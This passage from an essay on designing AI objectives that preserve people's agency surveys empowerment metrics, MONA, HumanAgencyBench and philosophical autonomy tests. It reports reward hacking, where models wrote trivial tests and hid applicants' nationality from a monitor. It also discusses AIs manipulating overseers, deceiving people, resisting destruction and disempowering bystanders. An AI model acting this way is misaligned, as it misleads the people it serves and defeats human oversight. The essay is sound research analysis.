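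In the other, a recommender shows people clickbait, which they like at first but which later makes them distrust the recommender. The objective keeps scoring clickbait by the tastes of people who have never seen any, so the damage never lowers the score. In general, cutting a causal route removes the AI's incentive to manipulate the person, but also its incentive to detect when it is harming her.

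Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most careful proposal allows a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction. This protects Derek, but it often leaves the AI with nothing to do. For example, if a version of Ruth who had taken up gardening preferred inaction, the AI could not go ahead with the writing teacher.

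Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* to the goal of leaving people's preferences alone. They argue that people form their preferences partly by using tools, talking to others and answering questions about what they want, so any AI that people use regularly will shape them. In their view, designers should decide which influences are acceptable and keep them within limits. If they are right, there may be no version of Ruth unshaped by AI to serve as the default, particularly if she has used it since childhood. There would still be a reason to remove a motive for manipulation, but the designer would also have to judge which influences are good.

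### Can anyone calculate the score?

Suppose lessons make Ines more skilful, and being more skilful makes her keener to practise. To score the lessons with her keenness at its default, we need to know how well she would do with the skill she gains from lessons and the keenness she would have had without them. Nobody can observe that combination, because the lessons change her skill and her keenness together.

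Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Apart from effects over a single step, experiments can't measure the path-specific effects their objective depends on. A designer can calculate them in a simulation or estimate them with extra assumptions. The designer also has to draw the right diagram, measure states of mind such as keenness, and decide what is delicate, which is partly a moral question.

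A very capable AI might at least supply the diagram. *Math for AI safety* presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that adapt well to changes in their environment. Under certain conditions, such an agent's behavior across those changes determines an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its score, and the model is exact if the agent always adapts perfectly. Such a model describes what happens after each possible change, but it doesn't generally determine how the same woman would do with the skill she would have in one course of events and the keenness she would have in another.

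### Rewarding a plan before anyone sees the result

A later method avoids much of this calculation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an AI to maximize only the reward for its current step. To make the AI useful over longer periods, an overseer adds approval for steps that seem likely to turn out well. The overseer has to judge each step without seeing what it leads to.

They prove, again with influence diagrams, that an AI trained this way has no control incentive over later states or rewards, while an ordinarily trained AI has one over all of them.

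They also tested MONA on language models. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In another experiment, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from its own summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary with ordinary training, but not with MONA.

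MONA handles the ten seating plans better than the path-specific objective does. All ten look equally fair to the organizers. If the organizers are the overseers, they give each plan the same approval, and the AI gets no credit later if Ines wins. Its better forecast therefore gives it no reason to prefer one plan over another. The same is true of the fifty coaches, as long as the overseer can't tell which one would lead to a win. The AI will recommend a coach who looks good to a sensible person, which is roughly what a human friend would do.

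This protection works only if approval doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval on how the rest of the loan task turned out with a fixed copy of the model, the AI went back to hiding the nationality. The rigging would return in the same way if a tournament overseer used a simulator to learn which seating plans favour Ines and then approved those plans.

MONA also can't prevent manipulation that takes only one step. A flattering remark to Ruth may win approval at once, and the AI still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. Giving the overseer an AI adviser may make manipulation harder, but *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* points out that the incentive remains, because the AI's behaviour can still affect its reward through the overseer's preferences. Ruth has the best claim to decide what help she gets, but appointing her as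 the overseer is risky because it gives the AI a reason to manipulate the person whose agency it was supposed to leave alone.

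## Would it be better to reward people's power to act?

An AI that aims for Ruth's novel has a reason to steer her towards it. The remedies discussed so far either leave some of that reason in place or stop the AI from helping. Perhaps the AI's goal shouldn't mention the novel. A designer could drop $X$ and reward the AI for what Ruth is *able* to bring about. If she can write a novel, train as a gardener or do neither, the AI gains nothing from her choosing one over another.

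The designer then needs a number for how much somebody can bring about.

### Counting what a person can change

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the best-known number in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. They treat the world as a communication channel, where a person's action goes in and a later state of the world comes out. Empowerment is the most information that the state can carry about the action:

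$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'), \qquad I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

Here $H(S')$ is an observer's uncertainty about the state, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions, and engineers call its value the *channel capacity*.

Suppose Ruth has four actions, each of which always leads to a different result. If she picks each equally often, the observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about which result will follow. Knowing her action removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Whenever actions have certain results, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of distinct results. If all four actions led to the same result, she would have $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If her action had no effect half the time and one of the four results occurred at random instead, she would have about 0.45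 bits.

Rewarding people's power to act would prevent the crudest kind of staged achievement. Ines beats the reversed chess program however she plays, so her moves don't affect who wins, and an AI that maximized her influence would have no reason to arrange such a game.

Does the number take the AI's own conduct into account? It does in the version that Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use. They average over what the AI's policy $\pi_r$ would do in the current state:

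$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

Suppose an AI waits until Maya has earned her money and then tops it up to exactly a million. The formula correctly gives her work no credit. But if the AI forecasts her earnings and pays the top-up in advance, the formula holds the gift fixed, as the act-level comparison does, and gives her full credit. So the formula fails to detect an AI that has already canceled out people's choices by predicting them.

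Until recently, researchers mostly computed empowerment in very small simulated worlds. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, found a way to maximize it in larger ones, and their agent learned to build a house in the survival game Crafter. However, the agent was increasing its own empowerment, not a person's.

### Options that nobody wants

Suppose the AI fits Ruth's desk lamp with a switch for four colours. Each of her four actions now comes in four versions, so there are sixteen distinct results and her empowerment doubles to 4 bits. The AI could even take away her paper and give her a lamp with sixteen colours, and her empowerment would still be 4 bits.

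Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that rewarding empowerment can go arbitrarily wrong. In their example, a person has three steps and four possible goals. The AI can either make the goals reachable or switch on a board of seven useless toggles. With the board, the person can flip one toggle or none at each step, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With real help, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An AI that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the board, and the person can't reach any goal. Adding more toggles increases the difference in empowerment without limit.

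Scrambled controls are a related problem. If someone randomly swaps the functions of the keys on a keyboard, each key still does something different, so the information stays the same, but the user no longer gets what they want.

### Counting goals instead

Both problems arise because empowerment has no place for goals. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, had already proposed a measure that does. They define a person's agency as the total value of the goals open to them,

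$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t}),$$

where $f$ combines how much a goal would contribute to long-term well-being with the person's capacity to achieve it. Only goals that promote well-being count, which excludes the lamp.

A plain sum would let a large gain on one goal offset the loss of another, so Mitelut and colleagues multiply a goal's new value by a penalty factor $\zeta_i$ whenever an action lowers that value. They then add up the results for everyone the action affects. The AI maximizes this total plus the expected approval of the person it serves.

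As written, the penalty can reject a plan that reduces the value of an activity but accept one that destroys it. Say writing is worth 5 to Ruth and gardening 3, and a plan would raise writing to 9 and lower gardening to 1. With a factor of −5, the plan scores $9 - 5 \times 1 = 4$, below her present 8, so the AI rejects it. If the plan instead lowered gardening to 0, it would score $9 - 5 \times 0 = 9$, and the AI would accept it. A penalty on the amount lost would avoid this.

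Simulations by Mitelut and colleagues show how options could disappear without anyone intending it. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random outside influences change how much the person values each action, all four stay in use. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever action it thinks the person values most, which slightly raises the value the person places on that action. This effect is 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ends up choosing the same action almost every time. A hard limit on how far the AI can lower the values keeps the other actions in use, a result the researchers call trivial.

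### Long-term human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed the idea of counting goals into an objective that a program can compute. They don't ask which goals are good for people, and the AI doesn't try to guess what anyone actually wants. It considers many goals a person might have and estimates how likely she would be to reach each one *if* she pursued it. Her power in state $s$ is

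$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that she reaches goal $g$. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, just as with empowerment.

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

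Two design decisions matter for Ruth. The probabilities depend on what the AI will do, so it can't score well by offering options it would later block. The AI also assumes that people plan cautiously, as if the AI might do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. This gives it a reason to make binding promises, because people who can rely on it reach more of their goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar objective from axioms. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total. They build the objective in four stages:

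$$C_h^g = \text{the discounted probability that } h \text{ reaches } g$$

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g (C_h^g)^{\zeta}$$

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\,\Big]$$

The first two lines give one person's power. The third combines everyone's power at one moment, and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. The last line combines all future moments and averages over what might happen, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ discourage swings over time and uncertainty. The AI is more likely to choose actions with a higher $L$, but it doesn't always pick the highest. Heitzig and Potham expect any such formula to miss something about power, and an AI that maximized it fully might drive whatever is missing to an extreme.

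The third line can protect a person's last choice, but the $\xi$ needed grows with the number of other people. Suppose Ruth and Ines have 1 bit each and $\xi = 1$. The sum, which the AI tries to make small, is then $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. If the AI takes Ruth's bit, her term rises to 1, so the sum stays above 1 however much power Ines gains. But if taking Ruth's bit would raise two other people from 1 bit to 3 bits each, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.25, so the AI would take it. To prevent this when a thousand other people start with 1 bit each, $\xi$ has to be about 10, and with eight billion it has to be about 33.

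In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a person shut behind a locked door. The robot wasn't told which square the person wanted to reach, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

The 2026 paper also shows in theory that the AI would ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and there is little hurry, it would ask once, which raises the discounted chance that they get what they meant from 0.89 to 0.96. It would usually let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good.

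It also limits how many options it offers, because people choose badly from long menus. The best number is roughly

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how accurately the person chooses. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, that means 19 options. Heitzig and Potham count this as an advantage over empowerment, where more options are always better. But with 19 options, this person picks the one she wants only 53% of the time. With five, she would pick it 83% of the time, yet that menu scores 1.8 bits against 2.4 for the longer one. A larger $\zeta$ would shorten the menu.

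### Does it stop the staging?

We can test the formula on Ines's championship by giving her two possible goals, to win and to lose. She can always lose on purpose in a real contest. With $\zeta = 2$ and the earlier invented numbers, her power is:

| What the AI does | Chance she wins if she tries to win | Chance she loses if she tries to lose | Her power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the contest fair | 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 |
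| Finds her a good coach | 0.6 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Lures her two strongest rivals away | 0.97 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Picks a seating plan by forecast | 0.999 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Alters the results so that she wins whatever she does | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alters the results if she asks | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If an AI is rewarded for Ines's ability to win, giving her a trophy she can't refuse scores zero. Giving her one whenever she asks gets the top score, and both forms of rigging score higher than coaching her. The AI therefore still has a reason to make winning easy.

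The AI can still favour rigging the match when her rivals' loss of power is counted. Suppose she has one opponent in a final. If the final is fair, each has a power of $\log_2 1.25$, and the sum in the third line, with $\xi = 1$, is $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$. If the AI tilts the match so that she wins with probability 0.97, the sum is about $0.52 + 1.00 = 1.52$. A lower sum is better, so the AI fixes the match, and fixing it for her opponent would score just as well. The preference for reliability causes this, because one player who is nearly sure of winning counts for more than two who each have an even chance. Raising $\xi$ to 3 makes the fair final better here, but if each player also has eight other things they can certainly do, fixing the match is better again.

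Ines's goal could be defined as winning by her own play, rather than having a trophy. The formula can handle such a goal if each state includes a record of how it came about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example "eat an apple after finishing the coffee", which becomes an ordinary goal once that record is included. But somebody still has to specify which histories count as winning by her own play, which means specifying the authorship condition again.

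Still, dropping $X$ removes much of the AI's incentive to change what people want. The AI has no reason to turn a violinist into a runner, because it gains nothing from her choosing one goal over another. It also gains nothing by giving Ruth an obsession with her novel, since that would ruin her chances of achieving everything else. But it still has an incentive to change how hard it is for people to get what they want.

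### Would Truman score high?

Suppose Truman can bring about 1,000 distinct results in his town and 24 more only by leaving. With the exit open, his power to act is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. Closing the exit reduces it to 9.97 bits, and Christof could make up the difference by offering 24 new flavours of ice cream.

Far more than 24 things are possible in the real world but not on the set, so an AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective would probably open the exit, as their robot opened the door. But the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities into goals. "Have a friend who isn't an actor" counts as one goal, and so does each flavour. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI could game the choice of list. Heitzig and Potham suggest making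 every possible state a goal. That removes the need to choose a list, but every colour of the lamp would then count again.

Heitzig and Potham's measure does better than empowerment when Truman doesn't know his situation. Empowerment takes the maximum over everything he could do, so an unlocked door he has never noticed counts in full. Their measure uses a model of what he would actually do to pursue each goal. If he would never find the door, it adds nothing to his measured power, and the AI has a reason to tell him about it.

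The same feature can reward deception. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. This could happen when everyone does better if each person wrongly expects the others to cooperate. Truman might therefore score higher if he trusts his neighbours than if he knows they are actors. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between how people expect others to act and how those others would act.

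Truman also depends on the producers for nearly everything. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI assume a small chance, at every step, that it will break down or start working against people. This raises the value of skills relative to favours, but a small chance isn't enough in Ines's case. If the AI breaks down, she has her usual 0.5 chance of winning. The coach therefore scores higher than the trophy on request only if the AI thinks it is more than 80% likely to be out of action on the day.

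### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves only one person can take power from other people nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in simulation, using 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each layout has a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to their own goal squares, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. By their definition, an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less influence over later states than it would with an assistant that acts at random.

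| What the assistant can do | Layouts where maximizing the user's empowerment disempowers the bystander | Layouts where inferring the user's goal does |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't have helped the user.

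Giving assistants more ability to interfere didn't always lead to more harm. When assistants that inferred the user's goal could freeze the bystander, they did so whenever the bystander got in the way. Assistants that maximized empowerment had less reason to, perhaps because they assumed the bystander would move at random anyway when they calculated the user's prospects. This is some evidence in favour of rewarding power rather than a guess about what someone wants.

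People get in each other's way on a crowded grid of 25 squares, so we can learn little about homes or offices from the percentages. But they do show that the harm can happen without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals with the new assistant.

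### What assistants do now

Nobody has trained a widely used assistant on Heitzig and Potham's formula, but researchers have tested whether existing assistants support people's agency. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, wrote tests for six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each. A language model marked the answers by deducting points for specified faults. Average scores for 25 models were:

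| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding manipulation of the user's values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

The tests of learning come closest to Ruth's problem. In one, a statistics student asks for help working out why a certain figure keeps falling, without being told the answer. Most models explained the method in detail and then gave the answer anyway, taking over the step the student had asked to do. Claude 4.1 Opus did best on these tests, with 62.0%, and GPT-5 scored 42.9%.

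No developer was best at everything. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Scores could also fall from one generation to the next. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on keeping social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

Whether these behaviours support agency is debatable, and some users would rather have a quick answer than a clarifying question. When Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people mark a sample of the answers, the people's marks agreed with one another less than the marking model's marks agreed with the people's average. Each test is a single exchange, whereas Ruth would work with an assistant for years. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since, so the scores don't describe today's assistants.

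Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train models to maximize these scores. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a similar warning about their proposed statistic for monitoring how much power users keep, because rewarding a system for scoring well on a measure makes the measure less reliable.

### Power that nobody uses

Even a perfect measure of power would leave out what Ruth wanted. She could have every option open to her and still spend her life choosing lamp colours. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, a goal she has already reached counts as 1, and a goal she could certainly reach in a moment counts as almost 1. So the AI gets almost no extra reward when she uses her power.

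An AI rewarded for people's power to act may even lose reward when someone commits to a project. Suppose Ruth could take up any of eight projects, which gives her 3 bits of power. If she signs a contract that ties her to the novel for three years, she can only finish it or break off, which is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham note that their AI has a reason to delay irreversible steps, because delay lets people keep the power to decide for longer. The AI does obey in the end, since a choice it never lets anyone carry out isn't power. But if it kept asking Ruth whether she was sure, it would not be much help with a first draft.

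This may be the right division of labour. An AI could look after Ruth's ability to write and let her decide whether to do it. The drawback is that the AI would have no particular reason to encourage her, even if a little encouragement would get her to finish.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which the AI gradually learns what a person wants and gives those goals more weight. This would make the AI more useful to Ruth. But the more certain it becomes that she wants the novel, the less her other goals count, until the formula rewards only her chance of getting a novel. Nothing in the formula would then stop the AI from paving over her garden if that made the novel more likely.

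## Do known rules and informed consent keep the success the person's own?

An AI that only looks after Ruth's ability to write can still choose its help by forecasting what she will do with it. A designer could instead restrict how the AI helps, for example by requiring it to use general rules that are the same for everyone, or to give only help that the person approves of. Golf meets both requirements, because everyone plays the same course and the players know that somebody put the bunkers there on purpose.

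### A world with better rules

Judges in many countries follow precedent, deciding a case as earlier judges decided similar ones even if they would have ruled differently themselves. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky says he used to find this absurd, since later judges should know more and no engineer feels bound by an old design. He changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, which is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can tell how a court will rule. The law should therefore be predictable, even when a different ruling would be better.

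He suggests that a very powerful AI could help people in the same way, by giving them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand and use, and otherwise leaving them alone. He compares such rules to gravity. Everyone knows that gravity makes no exceptions, so people learn how it works and build wings rather than pray to it, as they would to an AI that did make exceptions.

This idea already appeared in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The rules would be few enough to learn in a reasonable time, and they would work like laws of nature rather than regulations. One current "rule" he would like to replace is that people age, weaken and die.

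A commenter on *Free to Optimize* makes a similar comparison with unemployment benefit. The commenter would rather receive a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks than have an official decide how much money would be good for each claimant.

### Choosing the rules by forecast

Somebody still has to choose the rules, and an AI that can forecast every life under each set of rules also chooses how those lives go when it chooses a set. Suppose twenty sets of rules look equally good, and Ruth has a 0.3 chance of finishing her novel under each. If the results are independent, an AI with perfect forecasts will almost certainly find a set under which she finishes, as it did with Ines's seating plans. It can adopt that set, never interfere again and treat Ruth exactly like everyone else.

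But the same rules have to apply to everyone. Suppose there are a thousand people like Ruth, and under each set of rules 300 of them finish, give or take 14. If the AI picks the set with the most finishers, the number rises to about 327. With a million sets to choose from, it would rise to about 370.

To get all thousand to finish, the AI would need about $1/0.3^{1000} \approx 10^{523}$ sets to choose from. That sounds impossible, but the number of possible rulebooks grows very fast with their length. It takes only

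$$1000 \times \log_2(1/0.3) \approx 1{,}737$$

yes-or-no choices in the wording to produce that many, and a few dozen pages may leave room for them. So keeping the rules short enough to learn isn't sufficient protection for a small group. It does protect most people in a large one, because the AI needs about 1.7 more choices for every extra person whose life it wants to settle.

A designer could also forbid the AI to use information about individuals when it chooses the rules. The AI might know that 30% of would-be novelists finish a novel under one set of rules and 35% under another, but not which ones. It would choose the second set because it is better for people like Ruth, much as it might send Ines to a good coach without foreseeing her win. This restriction may not make the AI's choices much worse, because populations are easier to predict than individuals. In *Coherent Extrapolated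 Volition*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to something, but that probably couldn't predict that a particular person will walk into a barbershop in Spokane in five years.

The restriction also prevents rules that look general but are written for particular people. "Anyone who has abandoned two novels about lighthouse keepers gets a free cottage for a year" names nobody, but it may fit only Ruth. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* suspects that American legislators write complicated laws partly to hide advantages for their donors. An AI that knows nothing about individuals can't aim a rule at one of them, but it may also overlook people with unusual needs.

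Alternatively, the designer could limit how far ahead the AI may forecast. If it can forecast only one year ahead and the rules last for thirty, it can steer people's lives only in the first year. But if it revises the rules every year, it can steer every year of their lives, so the rules have to last much longer than the forecasts reach.

That conflicts with another part of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which says that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Yudkowsky wants this as a safeguard against mistakes by the AI's programmers. But the safeguard requires long forecasts and rules that can change quickly, and an AI with both can steer people again.

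### Rules that people can use

Many useful rules are simple to state but hard to apply. Enforcing "nobody dies by accident", for example, requires an understanding of what an accident is, while gravity works without any such understanding. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* worries that a better world would need rules so complicated that they amounted to an alien mind, even if a fairly friendly one.

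Yudkowsky replies that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. He also points out that simplicity depends on who is judging. A court's reasoning is far more complex than the equations of electromagnetism, but people predict it more easily because they can reason in a similar way. He admits that modern law fails his standard, since no one can know all the regulations. He proposes that anyone should be able to read all of the law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

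This answers the worry about understanding, but it leaves the AI some discretion. If Ruth falls off a ladder while drunk, someone has to decide whether that was an accident. If the AI decides such cases one by one, it can base each decision on its forecast of the results, and the general rule no longer limits it much. It could follow its own precedents, as judges do, which would at least let people notice when it treated Ruth differently from people in earlier cases.

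Fixed rules also allow disasters that an AI could have prevented. Another commenter complains that a predictable legal system repeats its mistakes forever. But fixed rules can provide for rescue. The rule "An ambulance comes to anyone whose heart stops" is general and stable, and doesn't depend on a forecast of anyone's life. Rules like that could prevent a great many deaths while still letting people fail at writing novels or playing chess.

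The problem is harder when people want the danger. Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024), about life after technology has solved every practical problem, briefly suggests zones where no machine will rescue anyone. *Book Review*, an essay about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a climber who enters such a zone, falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. The climber could agree on a safe word beforehand, so rescue would depend on her choice. But the essay asks whether the law should allow zones without a safe word, since some people may feel a climb doesn't count unless they could die.

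General rules aren't necessarily decent, either. "Anyone who abandons a novel loses their home" is short, stable and applies to everyone, but it turns the threat Ruth's landlord made into a law of nature. To exclude rules like this, we have to ask what people think of the rules and of the help they receive.

### Would she disown it?

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the philosopher John Christman gives a test of whether a person's values are her own. She isn't autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she came to have it would make her disavow it. Christman imagines a woman devoted to revolutionary activities who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If this discovery would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in question. People can pass the test without approving of their history. Someone can think that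 their upbringing was too strict and still accept the person it made them.

Christman's test is about traits, but a designer could adapt it to successes by adding to the authorship condition that $X$ counts only if the person wouldn't disown it on learning how it came about. This clause would have to supplement the first draft rather than replace it, because Ruth could happily approve of a ghostwriter without having written the novel herself.

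Truman would probably disown his fear of water if he learned that the producers had staged his father's death to cause it. He might keep his stubbornness, though he acquired that on the set too. His escape is less clear if Christof chose the strength of the storm so that Truman would survive it. Under the test, Truman decides whether to disown the escape. He might say that he sailed on when he thought he was drowning, and that nobody did that for him, or he might feel sick at having given Christof his finale.

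Suppose a pupil gets full marks in an algebra exam. She probably won't mind learning that her teacher always gave her exercises she could just manage. But if she learns that the last set of exercises was a copy of the exam, she will probably feel that she didn't earn the mark. The teacher chose the exercises carefully in both cases, so a ban on careful choosing would not distinguish between them.

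A player who wins an online match after three losses might learn that the matchmaking system gave her a beatable opponent to stop her from quitting. Some players wouldn't mind, because the system has to pair them with somebody. Others would feel that the company had given them the win. The same win could therefore count as an achievement for one player and not for another. That would be odd in a theory of achievement, but it suits an optimizer meant to give each person what she wants.

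*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes an older, slightly different version of the test from Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). In this version, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have inhibited it.

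The two versions of the test can give different results for the girl whom an AI turned from a violinist into a runner. If she had understood the purpose of the films about runners at ten, she might have refused to watch them, in which case her desire to run fails the older version. At seventeen she loves running and wouldn't give it up, so her desire passes the newer version. The newer version is easier for the AI to pass because it relies on the judgment of the person the AI has produced.

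Christman's test is also easy to pass because it sets a high bar for rejection. For him, alienation means wanting to repudiate a trait and resist its effects. Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, objects that this ignores everything between wholehearted approval and deep alienation. If Ruth learned that strangers had fed her sentences, she might wish they hadn't and feel a bit less proud of the book. That isn't repudiation, so the novel would still count as her own success. But if every regret disqualified a success, even a minor complaint about her editor could disqualify the novel.

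### Teaching her to approve

An AI that has to pass this test can either improve its help or change what Ruth would think of that help. Suppose that staging gives her a 0.99 chance of finishing, but there is only a 0.2 chance that she would accept a staged novel as her own. Staging then has an expected score of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a good writing teacher, whose help we can assume she accepts. So the AI first recommends philosophers who think that a planned action can still belong to the person who does it, and she finds them convincing. If there is now a 0.9 chance that she would accept the novel, staging scores $0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 0.89$, and the AI chooses it over the teacher.

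Christman anticipates cruder versions of this. He requires that the person's reflection, even if only imagined, not be the result of distorting factors that guarantee a particular verdict. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that stops someone from considering alternatives, and an education that leaves little opportunity to ask questions. This requirement would rule out hypnotizing Ruth. It may also rule out some of Truman's verdicts, since the producers worked hard to limit the questions he could ask about his world.

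But Ruth's reading list seems to pass. She can concentrate, nobody threatens her, the AI can include a few good essays on the other side, and a 0.9 chance of approval isn't a guarantee. If the designer instead excludes anything that makes approval *more likely*, that excludes every good argument for approving, including one from a friend.

We could apply the test a second time and ask whether Ruth would disown her new tolerance of staging if she learned that the AI had chosen her reading to produce it. She might well, but the AI could prepare her for that question too, and for the next one. Christman's rule against distortion is partly meant to stop this kind of regress, so the test can't work without it. Quante points out that when someone's approval seems mistaken, the rule against distortion is decisive. A designer would therefore need to know which influences are distorting, which is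 close to what the authorship condition was supposed to identify.

Holding Ruth to the standards she had before she met the AI would make the reading list useless. It would also mean ignoring her if she later changed her mind for good reasons, which is a problem with every fixed default.

### Asking her first

All this concerns what Ruth *would* say, so an AI could pass such a test without telling her anything. *The Politics of Persons*, a review of Christman's 2009 book of that name, makes two objections to relying on imagined reflection. Someone who has never questioned anything in her life could count as fully autonomous, and other people could judge on her behalf whether she is. The second objection is especially serious here, because the AI judging on Ruth's behalf would be optimizing for a high score.

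So the AI could tell her honestly, in advance, what help it plans to give, and she could refuse it. Many kinds of staging would then fail. If Ruth knows the AI has arranged for a stranger to say the right sentence within earshot, hearing it won't seem like a lucky coincidence. Ines would probably object if the AI told her it planned to lure her rivals away, and she could warn the organizers.

Disclosing a forecast can also make it false. If the AI tells Ines that it has found the seating plan under which she wins, she may relax and lose, or refuse to play. The AI would need a forecast that stays true after she hears it. It might find one, but she would then play the tournament already knowing that she would win.

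The timing matters as well. Before Ruth starts, she can turn down help she doesn't want. If the AI waits until she has spent three years on the book, all she can do is disown it, and she has a strong reason not to.

She might also give general permission, such as telling the AI to nudge her when her effort flags but not to tell her when it does. Each nudge would be secret, but she would have chosen the arrangement and could end it. This seems much better than staging that she knows nothing about. But the AI will interpret her permission as broadly as it can, so she has to specify what counts as a nudge.

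### Obstacles that people choose

Game designers make trouble for people all day long, and nobody thinks that this alone spoils a win. Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a philosophical defence of play, defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, set out the three parts of his full definition:

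1. *A goal that makes sense outside the game.* In golf, it is for a ball to end up in a hole.
2. *Rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it.* Golfers may not carry the ball to the hole.
3. *A willingness to accept those rules because they make the game possible.*

The third part excludes a farmer who uses the inefficient method of harvesting by hand only because he can't afford a machine. Truman is in the same position. He faces the storm only because he wants to get out, whereas a player who faced the same storm in a sailing game would have chosen it.

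Hurka uses the definition to explain why games are worth playing. Good games are difficult, and he thinks achieving something difficult is good in itself. People who play partly for love of the game accept its rules *because* they make it difficult. Hurka counts that love of a good thing as a further good.

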